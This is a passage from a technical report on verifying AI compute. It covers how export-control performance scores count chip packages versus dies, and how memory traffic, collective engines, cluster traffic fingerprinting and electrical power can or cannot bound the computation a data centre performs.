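At 16 bits, that gives the package a TPP of about 20,918. One compute die has an eighth of that, about 2,615.

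The package's score is far above 4,800, so it falls under part a of entry 3A090 regardless of its performance density. A single compute die's score is below 4,800, so its status depends on its density. It falls under part a if its density is at least 5.92, which for this score means an area of no more than about 442 mm².

Smith and Alla don't give the area, but they report 153 billion transistors in the package, which is enough to estimate it. Even if all of them were in the compute dies, each die would have only about 19 billion. At the H100's 98 million transistors per square millimetre, such a die would occupy about 195 mm². Its performance density would be at least 13, more than twice the threshold. It would fall below the threshold only if AMD packed its transistors less than half as tightly as NVIDIA does, which is unlikely on a comparable manufacturing process.

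The US government would therefore control the MI300X under part a whether it counted packages or dies, but only because of the density rule. Counting dies would also let a maker claim the exemption for chips not meant for data centres, because a single die, unlike the full package, scores below 4,800.

The density rule is easier to avoid in packages with several dies, because base dies with non-planar transistors, such as AMD's 6 nm ones, count towards the legal area. A designer could put one compute die on a large base die to bring the total area above 442 mm², which would move the product from part a to the somewhat less strict part b. The product would need more than 1,634 mm², about the area of two full exposures, to fall outside the entry altogether.

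The details matter more under the January 2026 rule because the MI300X package is only 82 points below the rule's TPP limit of 21,000. AMD's block diagram shows 40 compute units on each die, or 320 in total, and the package would score about 22,020 if all of them ran at the same clock. A laboratory certifying an MI300X would therefore have to confirm that the 16 spare units were permanently off. The strict reading, which also counts the general-purpose units, would add about 5,229 points and put the package over the limit even with the spare units off.

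Ironwood is the clearest case where the result depends on whether the package or the die is counted. The package performs 2,307 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, for a TPP of 36,912, and has a memory bandwidth of 7,380 gigabytes per second. It exceeds both of the 2026 limits, including the bandwidth limit of 6,500. One compute die has a TPP of 18,456 and a bandwidth of 3,690, and would fall below both limits. An exporter could argue for counting dies because Google's software lists each one as a device. The Bureau of Industry and Security's instruction to add up a chip's processing units supports using the package total, provided that "chip" means the package.

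### A rule for counting

A verifier should count dies, packages and logical devices separately, and state capacity per package. The package is the best unit because inspectors can see and count packages, makers usually publish peak speeds for them, and software settings can't change how many there are. Each capacity figure still needs a model name and a number format, since the capacities of two packages from the same maker can differ several times over.

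A maker could evade a per-package limit by selling the two dies of an Ironwood-style accelerator in separate packages, each under a limit that the combined product exceeds. Data would move more slowly between the dies, but users' software already treats them as separate devices. Splitting Blackwell would reduce performance more, because its dies depend on a fast coherent link to work as one. A limit on a site's total capacity, such as the draft international agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster, avoids this problem because the total stays the same however the dies are packaged.

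The package count should include hardware that is installed but not running. A full TPU 8i system has 1,152 packages, in 36 groups of 32. Gupta and Mugazambi describe up to 1,024 of them as active, so a list of active packages would omit at least 128.

The other two numbers are useful as checks. Ten Ironwood packages should appear as 20 devices, so a list of 24 would mean at least two packages are missing from the record. The number of devices per MI300X package can vary, but 64 devices require at least eight packages. A complete entry for the server with eight MI300X accelerators would list 8 packages, 64 compute dies, 32 base dies, the number of logical devices and the partition mode on the day of the inspection, and a peak of 1,307 trillion FP16 operations per second for each package.

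## Can memory traffic bound computation when dies share caches?

An accelerator can only multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic units, and most of those numbers start in HBM. A verifier who knew how many bytes a chip had read from HBM might therefore be able to calculate the most arithmetic it could have done. Caches complicate this calculation because they let the chip reuse data, and in a package with several dies, one die can use data that another fetched.

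### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves between the chip and its memory. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices in FP16 takes 1.1 trillion operations, counting each multiply-add as two, however the software arranges the work. If the chip fetched both inputs from memory for every multiply-add, it would move four bytes for every two operations, an intensity of 0.5. If it read each input matrix once and wrote the result once, it would move 403 MB, less than 1/5,000 as much, and the intensity would be about 2,730.

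Engineers use intensity to predict how fast a program can run. The usual method is the roofline model, from *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008):

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this gives a line that slopes upward and then goes flat at the chip's peak. The point where it flattens, called the ridge point, is the lowest intensity at which a program can reach that peak. Google's TPU 8i has a peak of 10,100 trillion FP4 operations per second, and Gupta and Mugazambi give its HBM bandwidth as 8,601 gigabytes per second. Its ridge point is therefore about 1,170 operations per byte. A program with an intensity of 100 could reach at most 860 trillion operations per second, or 8.5% of the peak.

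The ratio of operations to bytes depends on which traffic is counted. Williams and colleagues count only the bytes that pass between the caches and main memory. They call the result "operational intensity" because "arithmetic intensity" then referred to traffic between the processor and its caches. More recent work uses the second term more loosely; *KernelSight-LM* (2026), for example, defines it as operations per byte of data movement. For a verifier reading HBM traffic, the relevant bytes are those that cross the HBM interface.

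An engineer who applies the roofline model knows the program and can work out its intensity, but a verifier who has only a traffic reading has to assume the highest intensity that any program could achieve. A theorem gives that maximum for matrix multiplication.

### The least data a multiplication can move

When multiplying two matrices, a chip whose fast memory holds about 100 numbers could keep a 10-by-10 block of running totals there, then fetch 10 numbers from a column of the first matrix and 10 from a row of the second. It multiplies each pair and adds the product to one of the totals, so 20 fetched numbers allow 100 multiply-adds, or five per number. With room for S numbers, the same method gives S multiply-adds for every 2√S numbers fetched, or √S/2 per number.

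No method does better for large matrices. Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, consider an m-by-k matrix multiplied by a k-by-n matrix, which takes mnk multiply-adds. They prove that if the chip also adds the product to an existing matrix, it must read at least

2mnk/√S − 2S

numbers from slow memory. The proof divides the work into segments with R reads each. During a segment, the chip can draw on at most S + R numbers, namely those already in fast memory and those it reads. If it has *a* numbers from the first matrix, *b* from the second and *c* running totals, a geometric inequality limits it to √(abc) different multiply-adds, which is largest when *a*, *b* and *c* are equal. Setting R = 2S then gives at most S√S multiply-adds for every 2S reads, which is again √S/2 per read.

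A verifier can turn this around. If Q numbers crossed the memory interface while the chip worked on large multiplications, then

multiply-adds ≤ about Q√S/2

A known algorithm approaches this limit, so a better proof could not lower the ceiling under the same assumptions. An earlier bound that Smith and colleagues cite had a looser constant, which would have allowed nearly six times as much arithmetic for the same traffic. Ordinary software often moves more data than it needs to. Smith and colleagues show that a widely used algorithm for conventional processors moves close to the minimum for one level of cache but far more than the minimum for another. A verifier can't rely on this inefficiency, though, because an operator with something to hide could write better code.

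The theorem assumes that the chip performs every elementary multiplication of the ordinary method. Strassen's algorithm gets the same result with fewer, and *Graph Expansion and Communication Costs of Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2011) derives a separate bound for it. For large enough matrices, Strassen's algorithm also needs less traffic, so an operator using it could complete more matrix multiplications than the formula for the ordinary method seems to allow.

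It also assumes that the chip never computes anything twice. If the operator repeats a multiplication while the inputs are still in cache, the chip executes more operations with no extra traffic.

The 2S term is the most troublesome part of the bound. It allows for data already in fast memory when the multiplication begins, and for small matrices it cancels the bound. A chip could keep a small matrix in its cache and multiply it by a series of new results produced on the chip, without reading HBM.

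### A ceiling for the TPU 8i

At half a byte per FP4 number, the TPU 8i's 384 MB of on-chip memory gives an S of 768 million and a √S of about 27,700. HBM can deliver 17.2 trillion FP4 numbers per second. Each number supports at most √S/2 multiply-adds, or √S operations:

17.2 × 10^12 × 27,700 ≈ 477,000 × 10^12 operations per second

This is about 47 times the rated peak of 10,100 trillion, so a verifier who saw the memory running at full bandwidth could not rule out any speed up to that peak. Even if Google had understated the chip's speed by a factor of 40, the true speed would still be consistent with the memory reading.

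With 128 MB of on-chip memory, the amount in the TPU 8t, and everything else unchanged, the ceiling would be 275,000 trillion, or 27 times the rated peak. Cutting the memory to a third lowers the ceiling by only a factor of 1.7, because the ceiling is proportional to the square root of S. The on-chip memory would have to shrink to about 170 KB before full HBM traffic limited the chip to its rated speed.

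The ceiling is somewhat lower if the running totals are kept in a longer format. According to *All About Rooflines*, part of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, a TPU's matrix multiplication technically outputs 32-bit numbers, although software usually shortens them before writing them to HBM. If each total takes 32 bits, the largest square block that fits in 384 MB is about 9,800 numbers on a side, and the ceiling falls to about 17 times the rated peak. To rely on this lower ceiling, the verifier would have to know that the operator used 32-bit totals.

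Low HBM traffic doesn't prove that the chip is working below its rated peak, because the theorem's 2S allowance lets some multiplications run without any reads. The original ceiling drops to the rated peak when traffic is about 182 gigabytes per second, or 2% of the bandwidth. But on the TPU 8i, the bound on reads falls to zero for square matrices less than about 27,700 numbers on a side. How To Scale Your Model gives typical language-model layers as more than 8,000 numbers wide, with fewer than 1,024 tokens going through each copy of the model at once. A multiplication with dimensions of 1,024, 8,192 and 32,768 is about 77 times too small for the theorem to require any reads. It would still need HBM traffic if its inputs began there, but not if earlier work had left them on the chip. Some workloads could therefore exceed even the ceiling of 47 times the rated peak, which is already too loose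 to be useful.

Traffic can't show that a chip did *much* arithmetic either, since a program that only copies data can saturate the memory without multiplying anything.

### What shared caches add

Sharing raises the ceiling because it pools the fast memory of several dies. If a package has two dies that each hold S/2 numbers and can't exchange data, each die's reuse depends on its own memory, and the package's ceiling is Q√(S/2)/2. If either die can use what the other has fetched, the package can behave as one chip with a fast memory of S numbers, and its ceiling rises by a factor of √2, or 41%. For eight equal dies, the factor is √8, about 2.8.

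On the MI300X, data can reach a second compute die without crossing the HBM interface again. When a compute die needs a block of a model's parameters that isn't in its private L2 cache, the request goes to the shared cache. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) places this cache on the base dies, which AMD calls I/O dies, and not in the HBM stacks. On the first request, HBM supplies the block and the shared cache keeps a copy. When a second compute die requests the same block, the shared cache can supply it, and a meter on the HBM interface records nothing. AMD puts the shared cache's peak bandwidth at 17.2 terabytes per second, against 5.3 for HBM, so the compute dies can receive more than three times as much data as crosses the HBM interface.

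Data can also come directly from another compute die. *Fleet* (2026) explains that a request that misses the local L2 may go to a die that holds a newer, modified copy. Such requests seem to be rare. Chips and Cheese's *Inside the AMD Radeon Instinct MI300A's Giant Memory Subsystem* describes them as a tiny minority of memory traffic on the MI300A, a relative of the MI300X with CPU dies in the same package.

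The formula requires only a path between the dies that avoids HBM, not coherence. The TPU 8i's on-chip memory is managed by software, but the whole 384 MB counts if that software passes data between the two dies. Assuming the memory is split equally, the ceiling would be 33 times the rated peak instead of 47 if the dies couldn't exchange data. Coherent hardware passes data between dies automatically, so a verifier can't tell from the program alone which requests reached HBM.

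The size that belongs in the formula depends on where the verifier measures the traffic. S must include every place on the processor's side of the meter where data can stay. For a meter on the HBM interface of an MI300X, that means the shared cache, all eight L2 caches and the smaller memories inside the compute units. Registers matter too: the figures that Smith and Alla give for each unit add up to 152 MB. The choice makes a large difference to the ceiling, shown here for FP8 at full HBM bandwidth:

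| Memory counted as S | Size | Ceiling, as a multiple of the rated peak |
|---|---|---|
| One die's L2 | 4 MB | 4 |
| All eight L2 caches | 32 MB | 12 |
| Shared cache | 256 MB | 33 |
| All caches, local memories and registers | about 470 MB | 45 |

Using a private cache's size for HBM traffic could lead to a false accusation. Suppose the meter shows 500 gigabytes per second. With S set to 4 MB, the formula gives a maximum of about 1,020 trillion operations per second, or 39% of the FP8 peak. An operator who honestly reported 60% would appear to be lying. With S set to the size of the shared cache alone, the maximum is three times the peak, so 60% is possible.

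If a meter instead measured all traffic entering a compute die, the right memory size to use in the formula would be that die's own memory. On the MI300X, this is about 27 MB per die, of which the L2 is only 4 MB. The verifier would apply the formula to each die and add the results. The meter would count data from the shared cache and other dies as well as from HBM, so sharing would no longer hide any of that traffic.

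Operators can also change the traffic without changing the hardware or the job. *HipKittens* (2025) compared different orders for handing out the work in a set of matrix multiplications on AMD accelerators with eight compute dies. Under two of these orders, the L2 held the requested data almost equally often, 79% and 78% of the time. When it didn't, the shared cache supplied the data 7% of the time under the first order and 55% under the second. For the same number of requests, the share reaching HBM would fall from about 20% to 10%. A verifier who had calibrated the meter under the first order would conclude that the accelerator was doing half as much work under the second.

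### When traffic is informative

Memory traffic is much more informative about a chip that is generating text one token at a time, because the parameters it needs for each token are usually far too large to fit in the caches. *Fleet* measured this on AMD's MI350, where each compute die had to read 46 MB of parameters but had only a 4 MB L2 cache. For a single conversation, the L2 supplied the data for only 16.4% of requests in the layers that accounted for 95% of the running time.

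A model with 100 billion parameters in FP4 takes up 50 gigabytes on one TPU 8i. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* assumes that every generation step loads all the parameters from HBM, so at full bandwidth the chip could complete about 172 steps per second. Each step takes two operations per parameter for each conversation, so serving one conversation would use about 34 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of the chip's peak. This is a tight upper limit on computation, whereas the same memory reading could not rule out any level of computation when the workload was unknown.

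The result depends on knowing the batch size, which is the number of conversations the chip serves in each step. A batch of 64 would take 64 times as many operations as a batch of one, or 22% of the chip's peak, for the same parameter traffic. The chip would reach its peak at a batch of about 294. A verifier who knew only that the memory was busy couldn't tell whether the chip was serving one person or training a model at full speed.

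Some of the other traffic does grow with the batch. The chip keeps intermediate results for each conversation in a KV cache so it doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. Conversations generally can't share these data as they share parameters. How To Scale Your Model works through a similar case, in which each item in the batch has its own matrix, and finds an intensity of about two operations per byte in INT8 regardless of batch size. KV-cache traffic would be a useful indicator of how many conversations the chip was serving if a verifier could separate it from parameter traffic, but a total byte count combines the two.

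In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, so the verifier can't assume that every step reads the whole model.

Larger on-chip memories weaken the inference further. Vahdat claims in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the TPU 8i's memory can keep a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". Whether a large model fits depends on how many chips share it. The 384 MB on one TPU 8i holds 768 million FP4 parameters, but 1,024 chips together could hold 786 billion if they stored nothing else. In that extreme case, the chips could generate text with almost no parameter traffic from HBM, and a verifier relying on HBM readings would think they were idle.

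### Where an observer could measure the traffic

To use the HBM formula, a verifier needs to know how many bytes cross the interface between the memory stacks and the dies. In AMD's MI455X, this interface carries up to 23.3 terabytes per second between the dies and 12 stacks of HBM. An inspector can't probe those connections without opening the sealed package, so in practice the reading has to come from counters on the chip. The count depends on where those counters are. When the MI455X sends the result of one memory read to several processing units at once, a counter at the memory would record one read, but counters at the units would record several.

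Traffic between dies is just as inaccessible and harder to interpret. The MI300X's four I/O dies form a ring, and *Starscream* (2026) describes how data from a distant HBM stack travels around it to the compute die that requested it. If software spreads data evenly over the stacks, three quarters of what a compute die reads from HBM comes from stacks attached to other I/O dies. A meter on the ring would record this HBM data along with data from distant parts of the shared cache. Adding its reading to the HBM reading would count many bytes twice.

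The connections to the host processor and to other accelerators leave the package, so inspectors could meter them with their own equipment. On the MI455X, they carry up to 256 gigabytes per second to and from the host, 3.6 terabytes per second to and from accelerators in the same group, and 600 gigabytes per second over the wider network. The chip can encrypt its links to other accelerators in the group, which would hide the traffic's content but not necessarily its amount.

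For a meter outside the package, however, HBM is on the processor's side of the meter, so it counts as part of the fast memory. The MI455X's 432 gigabytes can hold 864 billion FP4 numbers. With every external link at full bandwidth, the ceiling would be about 200 times the chip's rated FP4 peak of roughly 40,000 trillion operations per second. The ceiling calculated from full HBM traffic would be about 28 times that peak, counting the L2 and the local memories as fast memory but not the registers. A memory-residency test, which checks that a chip is storing particular data, could take up some of the HBM, but filling three quarters of it would only halve the ceiling.

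The 2S allowance is also far larger at this boundary. For square matrices, the theorem requires no traffic into the package until they reach about 930,000 numbers on a side. An accelerator can therefore load a model once over a metered host link and run it at full speed for hours, while the meter records little more than the text going in and out.

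## How do on-chip collective engines affect estimates from network traffic?

A large training run uses thousands of accelerators that exchange results at every step, so the traffic between them may be a better guide to computation than the traffic of one accelerator working alone. A verifier who knew how much data each step moves could divide the measured traffic by that amount to count the steps, then multiply by the number of operations per step to estimate the total computation. Collective engines complicate this method because they change how much data each step moves.

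### All-reduce with four processors

Suppose four processors each hold four numbers, and each needs the total of every column:

| Processor | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

All-reduce is the collective operation that gives every processor all four totals. Software often splits it into two steps. The first, reduce-scatter, leaves each processor with one total: A has 7, B has 8, C has 9 and D has 6. The second, all-gather, copies each total to the other three processors.

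In the ring method, A sends only to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. For the first column, B sends its 4 to C, which adds 0 and sends 4 to D. D adds 2 and sends 6 to A, which adds 1 and gets 7. The other columns go round the ring at the same time from different starting points, so the reduce-scatter takes three steps. The all-gather takes another three, in which the processors pass on finished totals without adding anything. Each processor sends six numbers in total, one and a half times the four it started with.

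With N processors, a ring all-reduce takes 2N − 2 steps, and each processor sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of its data. NVIDIA's *3x Faster AllReduce with NVSwitch and TensorRT-LLM MultiShot* gives twice that figure because it counts data received as well as data sent.

Training needs all-reduce because operators usually run many copies of a model, called replicas, on different parts of the training data. Each replica calculates an adjustment, known as a gradient, for every parameter. All-reduce sums these gradients across the replicas so that they all make the same change.

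Running a trained model requires all-reduce when operators split each layer's matrices across several accelerators (tensor parallelism), because each accelerator then has only a partial result for the layer. In *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network*, Jiang, Su and colleagues (2026) count two all-reduces per layer in a typical language model. On a server with eight H200s handling few requests at once, they found that all-reduce took up to 49% of the time spent reading a prompt and up to 19% of the time spent writing the reply. Makers therefore have good reason to build hardware for all-reduce.

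### Where the summing happens

The accelerator's main cores can do the summing. They read the accelerator's numbers from memory, add the partial sums that arrive from other accelerators and send the results on. This leaves the cores less time for the model's arithmetic.

Google's TPU 8i has a separate engine for collectives, the Collectives Acceleration Engine, in its I/O die. Gupta and Mugazambi say it replaces the four SparseCores on Ironwood's compute dies and cuts the latency of collectives within the chip by a factor of five. According to ServeTheHome's account of Google's August talk, the I/O die is next to the networking hardware, so data no longer has to travel to a compute die or go through HBM. These are Google's claims, and xpu.pub's early analysis, *Google TPUv8*, criticized the company for not explaining the fivefold gain or saying how much faster whole workloads would run.

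A network switch can also do the summing. NVIDIA first built its version, SHARP, into switches for scientific computing, where the messages are small, and added support for the large messages of AI training in the second generation. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), a survey of such designs, describes arithmetic units in HPE's Slingshot switches too.

NVIDIA also has a version for NVLink, the network that joins GPUs within a server or rack. Each GPU collects an equal share of the totals. To get each one, it sends a load instruction to the switch. According to *MSCCL++* (2025), the switch fetches the corresponding number from every GPU, adds them up and returns the total. The GPU then sends this total back to the switch, which copies it to the other GPUs. Jiang and colleagues argue that routing the total through the GPU wastes bandwidth. They also note that the GPUs still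 have to issue these instructions, which typically occupies six of an H100's 132 blocks of cores.

### Do the additions belong in a capacity figure?

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters, trained as 64 replicas that together process 4 million tokens per step. At six operations per parameter per token, each step takes:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^6 = 1.68 × 10^18 operations

Summing 64 gradients for each parameter takes 63 additions:

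63 × 70 × 10^9 = 4.41 × 10^12 additions

The additions make up 2.6 millionths of the training arithmetic. The model's size cancels out, so the proportion depends only on the number of replicas and the number of tokens per step.

The proportion is higher when a model is running, but still tiny. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and runs on eight GPUs. Each token then requires 160 all-reduces of 8,192 numbers. These take about 9.2 million additions, which is less than 0.01% of the 140 billion operations in the model itself.

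A collective engine's maximum speed is also low compared with the main cores' speed, because numbers from other accelerators can't arrive faster than the links carry them. According to xpu.pub, the TPU 8i's links carry 19.2 terabits per second, which is enough for 1.2 trillion 16-bit numbers per second. One addition for each number would be about 0.01% of the chip's FP4 peak. The engine can also combine results from the package's own two dies, but Google hasn't published a speed for that.

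The same calculation works for switches. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) reports a combined NVLink bandwidth of 130 terabytes per second for the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack, which is 65 trillion 16-bit numbers per second. Jiang and colleagues give a figure of 2,250 trillion FP16 operations per second for a B200, so the switches' additions would be at most 0.04% of the rack's peak.

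TPP, the US export-control measure, leaves out a collective engine's additions because it counts multiply-accumulates, and a unit that only adds performs none. The dense operations per second that chipmakers usually advertise similarly reflect a chip's number of multiply-accumulate units (Qualcomm, 2025).

Future switches may not fit this description. Operators often store numbers in 8 bits with a separate scale factor, and a switch must multiply each number by its scale factor before adding them. NVIDIA's switches don't do this, but Jiang and colleagues have built a prototype design that does. Their design computes a sum of products, or multiply-accumulate, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count the switch as a processing unit.

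The verifier can safely leave the engine's additions out of a capacity figure after checking that the engine does nothing else. Without that check, a maker could label a powerful processor a "collective engine" and have its arithmetic ignored. The site's record should still list every collective engine and every switch that can sum, because they affect traffic much more than they affect capacity.

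### The effect on traffic

With a ring, each device in a large group sends nearly twice the size of its data. No method can send less in total if the devices do all the summing and copying themselves, because summing each number across N devices takes at least N − 1 transfers and distributing the result takes another N − 1. *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026) uses this minimum, which the ring achieves exactly.

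A switch that can sum breaks the assumption behind the minimum. Each device sends its data to the switch once, and the switch sends back the totals. With NVIDIA's NVLink version, the detour adds 1/N, so each GPU sends 1 + 1/N times its data:

| GPUs in the group | Sent per GPU, ring | Sent per GPU, NVLink in-switch reduction | Steps inferred by an observer who assumes a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 83% of the true number |
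| 8 | 1.75 | 1.13 | 64% |
| 72 | 1.97 | 1.01 | 51% |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, gradients in a 16-bit format take up 140 gigabytes. With a ring, each of the 64 replicas would send 276 gigabytes per step. If the switches summed the gradients instead, each replica would send its own only once, or 140 terabytes over 1,000 steps. An observer who assumed a ring would infer 508 steps from that traffic. The same error would make a training run that reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations appear to have used 5.1 × 10^24.

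In the MultiShot method that NVIDIA describes, the GPUs do the summing and the switch only copies the results. Each GPU sends (N−1)/N of its data to the others for summing, then sends its 1/N share of the totals once for the switch to copy. The total equals the size of its data, as it would if the switch did the summing, so a verifier can't tell from the volume sent whether the switches are summing.

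The operator chooses the method in software, so a verifier who calibrated the meter while the site used a ring could miss half the steps if the operator later switched to the collective engine. The method is also hard to guess. xpu.pub says it is unclear how commonly NVIDIA's customers use the company's collective acceleration, and expects Google's internal teams to be better placed than typical developers to use the TPU engine. For an upper bound, the safe assumption is that each device sends its data once, but this would make an honest operator using a ring appear to have run nearly twice as many steps as it did.

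Compression would loosen the bound further. Sending gradients in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the traffic again, so the verifier also needs to know the format. For inference, Jiang and colleagues estimate that their 8-bit design nearly halves the data sent, with little loss of accuracy.

Even an exact count of training steps wouldn't give the number of operations, because gradient traffic doesn't depend on how many tokens a step processes. If the operator doubles the tokens per step to 8 million, the arithmetic doubles while the traffic stays the same. This is a more serious problem than the choice of collective method because the error isn't limited to a factor of two. The verifier has to get the tokens per step from a declaration and find a way to check it.

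Traffic from tensor parallelism is more informative because it grows with the number of tokens. In the 80-layer example, each token adds 2.6 megabytes of data to all-reduce, however many conversations the GPUs are serving. If each of the eight GPUs sent 4.6 gigabytes per second, they would be processing about 1,000 tokens per second with a ring all-reduce or 1,560 with NVIDIA's in-switch reduction. A verifier who knew the model could convert either rate into operations per second. However, this traffic usually stays on the links that are hardest to tap.

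### What the other meters miss

A verifier might try to correct the traffic estimate by measuring activity inside the accelerator, but those measurements can also miss work done by a collective engine. When the main cores do the summing, it adds to their recorded activity and usually to HBM traffic. On the TPU 8i, the summing happens in the I/O die and, according to Google, needs no HBM accesses. A verifier who monitored only the compute dies and HBM would therefore miss it unless the engine had its own counters.

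NVIDIA's in-switch reduction is easier to detect. Jiang and colleagues explain that the switch's requests reach each GPU's memory as ordinary reads, and some cores stay busy issuing instructions. *TokenWeave* (2025), a paper on overlapping communication with computation, reports that this method significantly reduces core use, so a verifier should expect less core activity than with a ring. In Jiang and colleagues' proposed replacement, the switch would start reads of the GPUs' memory itself, and the cores would only signal when their data was ready.

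The missing activity has little effect on a count of operations, because the summing involves so few additions. It has more effect if the verifier estimates utilisation from core activity. When an engine takes over the summing, the freed cores can spend more time on the model, so the chip can do more work with the same peak.

A network tap between servers records only what leaves each server, and good software sends as little as possible. Suppose 64 GPUs in eight servers sum their gradients with a ring or an equally efficient method. They have to send at least 126 copies of the gradients in total. The minimum in *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* implies that only 14 of those have to pass between servers, because the GPUs in each server can combine their gradients first and send out only the sum. The tap could therefore record as little as 11% of the traffic, and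 it would record none if all 64 GPUs were in one NVL72 rack.

Each GPU in an NVL72 rack has a peak of 2,250 trillion FP16 operations per second, which gives the rack the peak of about 164 H100s, ten times the draft international agreement's threshold for a covered cluster. At full speed, the rack could perform 10^23 operations, the draft's limit on further training of existing models, in about a week. A network tap outside the rack might record only the model and training text going in and the finished model coming out.

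To see more, a verifier would have to tap the links between the GPUs and their switches. A tap there would record each GPU's contribution and the totals coming back, while one beyond the switch would record only sums. Baker and colleagues consider taps on links between chips very difficult, and taps at the server level easier but less informative. NVLink is also proprietary, so a verifier would probably need NVIDIA's help to interpret the recordings. *Link Wars* (2026), a critique of such interconnects, says NVIDIA has published no independently testable specification of how NVLink confirms a completed transfer or behaves when one fails.

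### Fingerprinting the traffic of a whole cluster

Taps can be useful even without estimates from traffic volume. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published one version of the paper in April, and another appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML.

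The proposed "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on the links between the cluster and the outside world. It would group the passing data and compute a hash of each group, a short code that would almost certainly differ if any of the data changed. The operator would keep the original data, and only the hashes would go to the verifier, who couldn't recover the data from them.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes and asks the operator to send the matching prompts and replies to a secure facility that both sides accept. The facility reruns the model on the prompts. If the rerun produces the same hash, the verifier knows that the recorded traffic matches the declared work. The verifier doesn't need to check every hash. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is.

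The device also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the traffic. Network packets contain fields that can hold arbitrary values, so the device overwrites them with random numbers that both parties help to generate. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise send a message by varying the gaps between them. Neither party has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the relevant signals, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier.

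Storage looks affordable. For 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's records would take up 200 petabytes for hashes and 1,260 petabytes for the operator's data. The disks for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting.

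The proposal makes several demanding assumptions. It covers clusters that serve language models to outside customers, so it would need changes for a cluster used only for training. Inspectors must ensure that all traffic goes through the device, with none sent by hidden radio or over the power lines. The rerun also has to reproduce the original output closely, but small differences in how hardware rounds numbers can change a model's replies.

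A verifier who tolerates those differences lets the operator hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel carries about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect exactly repeatable software to remove most of this channel. The device is still a design that needs testing. A Python simulation of it handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Other groups have built similar packet-cleaning hardware that works at that speed.

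Collective engines don't bias the method, because it doesn't infer anything from traffic volume. Traffic between accelerators never reaches the device, and Cankaya and colleagues leave taps on those links to a later paper. They acknowledge that the device prevents the results of secret computation from leaving the cluster but doesn't directly prevent the computation itself. Their proposal doesn't cover undeclared hardware elsewhere.

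The hashes are evidence of what work the cluster did, but not of how much more it could have done. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would show that the operator had no time or hardware left for hidden work. Like compute accounting, that argument only holds if the verifier already knows the cluster's capacity. If the GPUs were faster than declared, they could do hidden work in the time left over, and every hash could still match.

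## How tightly does electrical power bound computation?

Caches can hide memory traffic and collective engines can cut network traffic, but no accelerator can compute without electricity. A verifier could meter that electricity with its own equipment. If every operation used the same amount of energy, the verifier could divide the total energy by that amount to get the number of operations.

The energy an accelerator uses per operation varies widely in practice. Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications of one size on an A100 under different conditions and measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. One joule was therefore enough for anywhere from 51 billion to 1.27 trillion operations. They conclude that power on its own constrains computation only weakly. Even a verifier who has a perfect meter and knows the number format of the declared work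 can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the accelerator could do in that format at full speed.

### The power model

Their model splits the power that a chip draws into two parts:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F the number of operations per second and r the energy per operation in joules. P₀ is the overhead, the power used for anything other than computing, such as leakage current, cooling and idle circuits. The meter measures only P. The operator can change r, F and P₀ from moment to moment, so the same reading could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy, many that each use little, or a chip with a high overhead.

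The energy per operation comes from the physics of switching. When a circuit changes between 0 and 1, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the energy this takes grows with the square of the voltage:

r = α × (C / N) × V²

Here C is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, α the fraction of it that switches in a cycle, N the number of operations per cycle and V the supply voltage. The clock frequency cancels out because doubling it doubles both how often the circuits switch and how many operations they complete per second. A faster clock still has an indirect effect, since it usually needs a higher voltage.

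Kimpson and colleagues separate four influences on r:

| What varies | Conditions compared | Change in energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP32 and INT8 | 13.5 times |
| Data values | most and least expensive of six patterns | 1.88 times |
| Data location | HBM and on-chip cache | 1.04 times |
| Voltage | 10% above and below normal | about 1.5 times (estimated) |

Number format matters most, because shorter numbers need less circuitry and let the chip do more operations per cycle. Data location has little effect on a large matrix multiplication, but Kimpson and colleagues expect it to matter much more in programs that reuse their data less.

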